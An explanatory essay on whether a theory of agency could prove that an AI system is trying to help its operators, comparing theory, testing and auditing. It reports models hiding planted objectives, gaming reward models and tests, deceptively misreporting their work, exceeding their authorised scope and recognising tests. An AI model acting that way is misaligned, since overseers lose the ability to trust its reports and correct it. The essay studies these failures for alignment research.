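# Can a theory of optimisation and agency certify that an AI system is trying to help its operators?

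## What a certificate of helpful intent would have to show

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, run a process that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system scores well, and then test the result. A good score shows how the system behaved in the cases they tried, but not what it is aiming at, if anything, and therefore not how it will behave in other cases.

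Some researchers hope to close that gap with a mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems. They want to be able to prove that a particular AI system's objective is to help the people who run it (its operators), without first writing down everything those people value. Others would rather test trained systems or limit how much any system can affect, and some doubt that "the system's goal" is an exact notion. Much of the dispute depends on what a few words mean that people use loosely in ordinary speech.

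### Optimisers, agents and learned objectives

A policy is the rule, explicit or not, that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. An optimiser is a system that steers what it affects towards a small set of the many possible outcomes. A strong chess program is an optimiser because, whatever its opponent plays, the game tends to end in one of the relatively few positions where the program has won. An agent is an optimiser that chooses its actions by their expected consequences. To do this, it needs a world-model, an internal representation of how its environment works, to predict what each action will lead to. It also needs a ranking of outcomes, which theorists usually express as a utility function that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers.

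One formula combines these. Let ρ(o | π) be the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and let u(o) be the utility of that outcome. The world-model supplies ρ and the utility function supplies u. An ideal agent follows the policy that maximises the sum of ρ(o | π) × u(o) over all outcomes. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what this formula leaves out. The formula does not specify which possible worlds the agent should consider. For an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, it also does not define what "would happen" if the agent took an action that it will not in fact take.

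Researchers also disagree about how strictly to define "optimiser". Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans to find ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser under this definition, although the person who searched through possible designs for it was. A definition based only on outcomes has more trouble excluding the cap, because it does keep the water in. Several researchers have proposed formal measures for distinguishing optimisers from other systems.

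The training process is an optimiser, because it searches for internal numbers that score well. The system it finds may sometimes be an optimiser too, with a learned objective that nobody specified. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective, and they call the objective that engineers specify for training the base objective. Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans have aims of their own and some decide not to have children. They also describe a program trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

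More training does not remove the ambiguity. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the gap between a trained model and a perfect solution of its training problem into three errors: the family of models may not contain the perfect solution, the data are a finite sample of the situations the model will meet, and training stops short of the best fit. They give most weight to the finite sample because it changes the objective that training optimises. Far more predictors fit a finite set of data than are also correct about situations outside it.

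Suppose a cleaning robot has passed every test its makers devised. In each trial the room ended up clean, it looked clean to the operators, and they marked the trial a success. This record fits at least three objectives equally well: a clean room, a room that looks clean to the operators, and the operators' approval. All three were achieved together in every trial, but outside the trials they can lead to different behaviour. If the robot aims at a clean-looking room, sweeping dust under the rug serves that aim as well as putting it in the bin, and is quicker. If it aims at approval, falsely reporting that it cleaned a room it never entered may be enough.

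Soares and Fallenstein describe a more general form of the same problem. An agent that is extremely good at maximising a reward computed from its own observations will probably find a way to take control of those observations, instead of changing the features of the world that the reward was supposed to track. They argue that punishing these attempts only gives the agent a reason to placate its programmers until it no longer has to.

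### Trying and succeeding

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP in 2021. His model is a human assistant who does their honest best, and who can misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Suppose a robot throws out a heap of papers because it has wrongly concluded that its operators want them gone. By Christiano's definition the robot is mistaken but already aligned, so better information would make it more helpful without changing its alignment.

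Other definitions require more. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", so a well-meaning mistake counts as a failure. Soares and Fallenstein call a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which requires a judgment about which goals are beneficial. The narrow definition appeals to anyone hoping for a proof, because a proof that a system is trying to help concerns only the system and what its aims refer to. A proof that it will succeed must cover everything the system might not know about the world.

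Critics object that this narrow definition treats some urgent dangers as mere incompetence, such as a sincere helper corrupting its operators' values with wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Christiano himself called the definition very imprecise. He thought it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system, and that "what the operator wants" was even harder to apply.

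Even the robot that really aims at a clean room doesn't meet this definition. It vacuums while someone is on the phone and throws away the half-built model on the desk, because it pursues only a clean room, while its operators also want many other things. The natural remedy is to tell it about those other things.

### Why nobody expects to write the values down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (presented at NeurIPS 2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) call a complete specification of human preferences "impractical, if not impossible" and examine the harm an incomplete one can do. Their model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute a human cares about. The human's utility function U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint function C limits which states are feasible, and it also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point increasing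 one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It then changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, and pushes the proxy to its highest attainable value, or upwards without limit if there is none.

If the process settles anywhere, it settles with every ignored attribute at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute in the proxy.

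This need not be a disaster, since some floors are harmless. The paper's main theorem gives the exact condition under which harm is guaranteed. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states worth at least that much to the human must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If so, then for every incomplete proxy and any method of search, optimisation will bring the human down to any given level of utility, however low, or below it, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails.

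The paper's worked example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the ranking starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If the system maximises revenue plus engagement, it ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. An even split of 5 units each would have given 20. In the paper's run of the example, true utility rose at first and only later fell, so early tests could mislead.

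The theorem depends on the proxy staying fixed and on the robot being free to sacrifice any attribute the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens when either assumption is dropped. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, each gain in the proxy is a real gain for the human, but the robot must then avoid changing a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, the human can replace the proxy at short intervals. This does not help against a worst-case robot, which she does best to switch off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources and gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for proxy ones, a proxy built from what she currently cares about most makes her better off, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with her reactions and does not obstruct her updates.

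In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound has the form D/p, where D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is small, any particular safe outcome will probably be unreachable, so the designer must specify many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of entries. In their model, an incompetent agent is harmless, as when a robot with an untrained network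 simply falls over. They also prove that an agent under a suitably tight limit on its optimisation can do better than the incompetent agent, given only a modest amount of information about what the designer wants.

The qualitative point is more secure than the figure in terabytes, because the bound rests on a strong assumption, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They assume that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are far more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters of equal value and argue that the clusters help little, but that argument assumes a deterministic environment in which all members of a cluster are equally reachable.

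In both papers, the designers supply the content of the objective, which then stays fixed. In the newer paper, the proxy may depend on the environment only through the designer's true preferences, so the agent cannot look up what the designer left out. Neither theorem covers an objective that refers to the operators' wishes and takes its content from them, and the hope for a certificate relies on this exception.

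### What it means to certify

A certificate consists of a theorem, the assumptions it rests on, and a check that the actual system satisfies those assumptions. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects examples from cryptography of what happens when one of these parts is weak. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which the formal statement of security had left out. Other attackers read secrets from a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually don't cover. In 2009 cryptographers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme whose four-page proof contained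 an error.

MIRI concluded that proof adds confidence but never delivers certainty. People still disagree about how much confidence it can add for AI. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) looks to proof because it expects empirical testing to be "insufficiently reliable for certification", but *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that predictions about real-world systems are always estimates.

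For helpful intent, the statement to certify breaks into four claims.

1. The system has a goal. The robot might be a bundle of habits, such as running the vacuum at the sight of crumbs, with no outcome that it steers towards when the habits misfire. "It is trying to help" would then be neither true nor false. Finding some utility function that fits the behaviour is not enough, because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, one fits even a brick: the function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else.

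2. Someone can find out what the goal is. The robot's test record is compatible with three objectives, so the evidence has to come from its internal workings or from a theorem about systems of its kind. A capable system makes this harder. It could learn what its trainers reward and pursue that only as a means to something else, and Hubinger and colleagues call this case deceptive alignment.

3. "What the operators want" picks out something definite, without a list. A proof needs a mathematical stand-in for that phrase, and the stand-in must refer to the operators' wishes themselves. Their smiles, their ratings and the view from their camera all went along with those wishes in every trial.

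4. The match between the goal and the operators' wishes lasts. The robot keeps learning after its makers certify it, and a more capable system might design its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a designer cannot check in advance everything a smarter successor would do, since a successor whose every choice the designer could predict would not be smarter. The tempting shortcut is for the designer to argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's must therefore be sound too. In formal logic that shortcut runs into Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

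## The case for a theory of agency

Researchers who want a theory of agency argue that nobody can prove these four claims yet because nobody can state them exactly. Soares and Fallenstein set out this argument in MIRI's 2014 agenda, giving as one example a search process that surprised the people running it. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that imitated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

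Soares and Fallenstein conclude that extensive testing is not enough for a system smarter than its designers if only intuition suggests that the results will carry over to real use. The radio example is equally awkward for theorists, since a simplified model would have missed the radio. Soares and Fallenstein want to know precisely what problem the system should solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second question has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first can start now.

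Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no position on a chessboard dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in which a machine lays out every possible continuation as a tree and works back from the final positions to the best move. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it can say what a practical shortcut approximates and why it ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of the ideal solution for general intelligence.

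### The three parts of the 2014 agenda

The largest part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design, is about how to build a system that dependably pursues whatever goal it has, including in situations its designers never imagined. One open problem is how such a system should handle uncertainty about logic. Someone can know every chute and lever in a machine and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory rules this out by assuming that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. Almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, and an agent's reasoning about a world that contains the agent certainly does.

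Error tolerance is about designers' mistakes, such as an incomplete definition of deception. If designers penalise deception, a capable agent could obey their formal definition and still mislead people in ways it doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designs in which the incentive to deceive never arises, and they call the reasoning behind such designs corrigible.

Value specification is the problem of how a system could learn what its operators want. Intelligence isn't enough, because an AI system could understand its operators' intentions without adopting them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraception. The system could also learn the wrong rule from examples. If the operators label scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may also give high ratings to human-shaped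 puppets that mimic happiness. The system would have to notice ambiguities in its examples and ask about them.

The agenda leaves out problems that ordinary AI research is likely to solve, and problems that people could safely hand to future AI systems. If a system has reason to deceive its programmers, they can't safely ask it to design the protection against deception. Some readers thought that work on decision theory and logical uncertainty was general AI research with little bearing on safety. Soares and Fallenstein grant that progress on these topics might make capable systems easier to build. They reply that people might build such systems without that progress, using methods they don't understand, but would be unlikely to make them safe that way.

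### Agents inside the world they reason about

The usual starting point for such a theory is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each environment is represented by a program, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin n times. As observations come in, AIXI drops the programs whose output doesn't match them, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, calculated from the remaining programs.

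No computer could run AIXI, but it can still be useful in theory, as Shannon's game tree was despite being too large to build. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises a different problem. AIXI is separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can consider every possible game. A real agent is much smaller than the world and has no such clear boundary with it. It can reason about and change itself, and it is made of ordinary parts, some of which may work against the others.

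To model its environment in full detail, a cleaning robot would have to model itself in full detail, and that model would have to be as big as the whole robot. The true environment is therefore not among the robot's hypotheses, and this limit on size alone undermines most of the known guarantees. One guarantee still holds, even if every hypothesis is wrong. If the robot starts by giving a hypothesis a weight of 1/1024, its own predictions will never fall more than ten bits behind that hypothesis's predictions in total, on the usual logarithmic score.

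But an agent can predict nearly as well as the best available expert without finding the truth. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads a third of the time or that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The agent will forever swing between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

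*Embedded Agency* lists further failures that can occur when the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses. The agent's probabilities may not match frequencies, and it may get causal structure wrong or estimate latent variables badly. Latent variables matter most for certifying helpful intent, because what the operators want is one of them. A robot might predict its camera images extremely well and still be wrong about whether the people in them are content. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. If someone proved on that assumption that an AIXI-like agent would come to serve its operators, the theorem would not show whether a real robot would do so.

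The missing boundary also leaves "would happen" undefined for actions that the agent won't take. For example, an agent that wants only money and knows its own program might choose between $5 and $10 by looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

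Nobody expects a real robot to lose money this way, and *Embedded Agency* states that it is not linking such puzzles directly to particular accidents. The puzzle shows that "choosing the action with the best consequences" has no agreed definition for an agent that is part of its world. Some obvious repairs fail, such as making the agent uncertain that it faces this choice. An agent that is 95 per cent sure can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does face the choice.

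In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy adds difficulties that arise even if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy wants a guarantee that a learning agent will eventually behave well in the world it inhabits, not just on average across hypothetical ones. Irreversible mistakes can prevent this. Suppose that in one world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while in another world the reverse is true. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't be sure of choosing well, and it can't undo its first action once it has learned the result.

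Learning can also take far too long. An agent guessing a 40-bit password, with no feedback on partly correct guesses, needs about 550 billion attempts on average, even though the password contains very little information. Anyone trying to prove that a system will learn its operators' wishes has to show that it can do so in a practical time and without a disaster along the way.

### Proofs, tests and exact concepts

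Kosoy's main argument for mathematics comes from cryptography. Given a proof that a design is aligned, engineers would only have to decide whether to trust the assumptions of a mathematical model. Without a proof, they depend on a chain of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption.

Cryptographers have a large advantage in deciding which assumptions to trust, because their central assumptions concern sharply defined mathematical problems, such as factoring, that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. Kosoy expects that checking the assumptions behind an alignment proof might require physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Stated assumptions are still easier to challenge than a general feeling that a system seems fine, but some may be very hard to confirm or refute.

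Kosoy also argues that extending test results to new tasks, larger systems or different training methods requires a theory. *Embedded Agency* gives an extreme example. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The operators can't understand the code, so they watch the output. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate. Therefore, no computable testing schedule is long enough to catch every late 0.

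This example is a worst case. It assumes that the operators learn nothing by looking inside the program and that it could be any program, whereas training produces a much narrower range of systems. The example therefore doesn't estimate how often tests mislead people about trained systems, but it shows that a clean test record supports a conclusion about future behaviour only together with an assumption about where the program came from or how it works. Kosoy thinks theory and experiment together can be very powerful here, even if the theory yields no numerical predictions of its own.

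A related problem, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure of success tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this happens.

- Selection exaggerates: a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that is less good than its height suggests.
- The link was never causal: carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain.
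- Strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
- Another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

The last two tend to appear only when optimisation becomes strong, so a test on a weak system may give no warning of them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth draws from this the hopeful conclusion that an exact concept of what people care about would withstand strong optimisation. He reasons that a measure fails because it differs somewhere from what people care about and a strong optimiser finds the difference, whereas an exact concept would not differ anywhere.

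Information theory provides an example. Suppose engineers want a device's output to reveal nothing about a secret number, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. They might train the device until the correlation between output and secret is zero. A device that outputs the square of the secret passes this test, yet anyone who sees its output knows whether the secret is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits for this device. It is zero only when the output reveals nothing about the secret, so engineers can use any amount of optimisation to push it to zero and still get what they intended.

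Nobody has an equally exact definition of "what the operators want". Wentworth's work on natural latents, which are quantities that different minds should all come to represent, is partly meant to make such definitions possible. His argument shows why an exact concept would be useful, but not that one exists for human wishes, which may lack the clean structure that information turned out to have.

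In an update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares (2018) applied a similar standard to the field's own vocabulary. He suspected that current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were "incapable of supporting the necessary precision", and part of his evidence was his own difficulty explaining them without talking nonsense. One example is the idea that some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, reasons about a board, while a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest reasons about the world, despite being wrong about much of it. Soares could not say exactly what makes the difference, so he could not say exactly which systems the danger applies to.

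MIRI calls the remedy "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Michael Faraday filled notebooks with correct intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations that anyone could learn and use. MIRI hoped to move from intuition to theory in the same way. Soares admitted that the case for its progress still rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, which left outsiders with even less evidence to judge by. It chose this policy partly because insights about safe systems might also help people build more capable ones.

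### Whether the theory would reach "messy" systems

Sceptics doubt that such a theory will apply to the systems people build. As of 2017 they could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. AIXI, the closest thing to such a description, has had little practical use. Researchers may in principle be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal reasoner, but the description might not help them find out how the network could fail. The approximation might also lack the properties that the theory guarantees for the ideal. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, which sceptics counted as further evidence against it.

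*Embedded Agency* replies that critics mistake the purpose of a theory. A computer scientist who studies an algorithm too slow to run is trying to learn something that will also apply to faster ones. Soares makes a similar point about probability theory. Someone can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but probability was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. This reply answers the complaint that nobody could run AIXI, but it is weaker against the complaint about track record, because the hoped-for benefit lies in the future and both sides can cite theories that did or didn't prove useful.

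*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers the doubt about relevance with a dilemma. If people don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI system either lacks it, and is then probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI systems, or has it for reasons nobody understands, and is then probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target. The first half matters only to those who want a system powerful enough to protect everyone, since someone who wants a limited tool can accept that it will lack some abilities. The second half assumes that a system can't be aligned unless its builders understand every significant part of how it works, which people who work on trained systems dispute.

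The longest-running version of this dispute is between MIRI and Paul Christiano, who proposed the narrow definition of alignment. They have disagreed about whether to align "messy" systems, which come from a large automated search such as neural network training, or to develop "principled" ones that follow from a theory of good reasoning.

MIRI worries that training messy systems hides a problem without solving it. If a network learns to guess which mathematical statements are true, it must be dealing with logical uncertainty somehow, but its builders know no more about how to do so than before. The builders of a chess program that searches Shannon's tree, by contrast, can explain why it makes each move. Soares wrote in the 2018 update that systems built on principles like those of the time would remain too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making them robust. MIRI's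 new research therefore included a search for a different foundation for optimisation that would be transparent from the start.

Christiano starts from the concern that people will use unsafe systems if safe ones are much weaker, so he looks for ways to turn whatever technique works best into an equally capable aligned system. He also thinks that the details of good reasoning may be as untidy as biology, in which case a clean theory would leave out most of what makes a system capable. The success of deep learning supports this view, because its systems learn their methods from data instead of having them written in by programmers. So does the fact that AI laboratories have continued to build trained networks.

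His approach has to work for whatever technique turns out to be strongest, while MIRI needs only one design that works. He accepts this harder requirement partly because a failure would be informative. He expects most technical problems to have either a solution or a clear reason why no solution exists, and if researchers found a clear reason why messy systems can't be aligned, they would know where to look next.

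The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Both think that a capable system needs rules of reasoning that it can learn on tasks people can check and then apply to tasks they can't. Both also accept that a brute-force search for such rules may find an agent with goals of its own, and that theoretical work is worthwhile. But according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI are still messy, and nobody has made them precise.

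In 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In doing so, it conceded a good deal to anyone who doubted that the theory would be ready when people needed it. But it did not concede that testing is enough, or that messy systems are safe to build without the theory. If anything, its call for governments to halt the most advanced AI development follows from still believing that such systems are unsafe without the theory, while no longer expecting the theory in time.

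Others have continued the mathematics. Kosoy reported in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no obstacle had cast doubt on the programme as a whole, though most of the work remained and it was hard to know whether a solution would arrive in time. Kosoy thought many of the open problems were ready for people to work on in parallel, and so disagreed with Soares's argument that adding researchers to the same alignment programme helps little. Kosoy planned to spend the following years recruiting. By then the programme also had a proposed protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. University researchers have taken up related questions. In 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved a lower bound on how much a fixed objective must specify.

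## The case for testing systems or bounding their effects instead

Christiano is willing to work with messy systems partly because he thinks a system doesn't have to be exactly right to be safe. If an AI system had to share all its operators' values, testing could hardly show that it did, because tests always miss some small errors. But he argued in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* that a roughly helpful system will help its operators find and fix the errors that remain. If so, testers need to establish far less than a theorist would want to prove.

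Other researchers try to prove a limit on the harm a system can do, whatever its aims. Both this approach and testing can proceed without a theory of agency.

### Why roughly helpful might be enough

Suppose the cleaning robot is trying to do what its operators want but has several false beliefs about what that is. It thinks they like the furniture against the walls and don't mind noise. The operators also want to know what the robot is doing and to be able to change it, and the robot can understand this wish much more easily than their taste in furniture. If it does, it will answer questions honestly, point out decisions they might dislike and accept changes. When they move the armchair back, it will learn where they want it. If it helps to design its own replacement, it will try to make that robot correctable too.

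Christiano described the result as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts anywhere within the basin should end up somewhere acceptable. A robot that pursued a fixed list of values would lack this tendency, because if the list were slightly wrong, the robot would have a reason to protect the mistake from correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about updating a proxy supports the same view. In their model, frequent updates helped the human as long as the robot didn't obstruct them.

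The argument covers only systems that start inside the basin, and nobody has measured how wide the basin is. A robot that aims at approval starts outside it, because the robot has a reason to hide anything that would reduce that approval. Someone still has to find out whether training has produced a robot of this kind or one that starts inside the basin.

### Audits with a known answer

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to grade because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

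The objective concerned reward models, which are networks that developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score another model's answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these errors and trained it not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Separate habits wouldn't extend to those errors, so the model seems to have acquired something like a goal of doing whatever reward models score highly.

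Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to investigate. The three that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the objective. They used several methods, including tools that break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The training data was also unusually informative because it contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting.

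The most systematic follow-up is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models built from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models differ in how they learned the behaviour (from example conversations or from documents describing it) and in how thoroughly the researchers trained them not to confess it. The auditor, an AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses at the behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success.

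The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent using the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

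Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than the 2025 experiment might suggest. They raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which pushed models towards honesty, led some of them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. None of the tools searched the training data. The successful teams in 2025 could do so, and their success may owe more to that access than to their view of the model's internal activity.

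How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the auditor finds hidden behaviours. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent when the auditor finds hidden behaviours 58 per cent of the time, but only to about 8 per cent when it finds them 22 per cent of the time. Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because it tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one kind of model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

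These rates could be too high or too low for the models people worry about. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by a short round of training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. But a stronger auditor with better tools might do much better.

They found that evidence was often easier to get than the right hypothesis, which bears directly on whether auditors need a theory. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the automatic tests expected. A tool that read the model's internal activity found a concept for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know what kinds of goal a trained system could have may not recognise evidence of one.

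### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers already rely on evidence of this kind when they decide what to release. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the tests still had limits.

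The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lesser claims, based on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the current models' own training, and its alignment tests. Taken alone, each of the four supports a rating of at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

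Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, but some of these could fail for the same reason. If models had become good at recognising tests, the latest results would be misleading, and the favourable experience with earlier models might be too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, saying that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

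The rating also depends on more than intent. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. A model could therefore be rated "low" even if no one is sure what it is trying to do.

A few weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how Anthropic's models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In July, the company had revealed that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Supporters of testing can point out that Anthropic revised its estimate in response to new evidence, although that evidence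 came from things going wrong.

OpenAI went further and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. According to the original Wall Street Journal report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz excerpts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without asking permission. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", on which the model had improved. A system that gives up at every obstacle never exceeds its authority, but it is not much use.

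This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that testing works. Researchers found a fault in a model's conduct before the public had access to the model, and the company gave up a planned release. But a failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. Misreporting in a test shows that a model misreports its work at least sometimes, while a model that reports honestly in every test may be honest in general or only when someone is likely to check.

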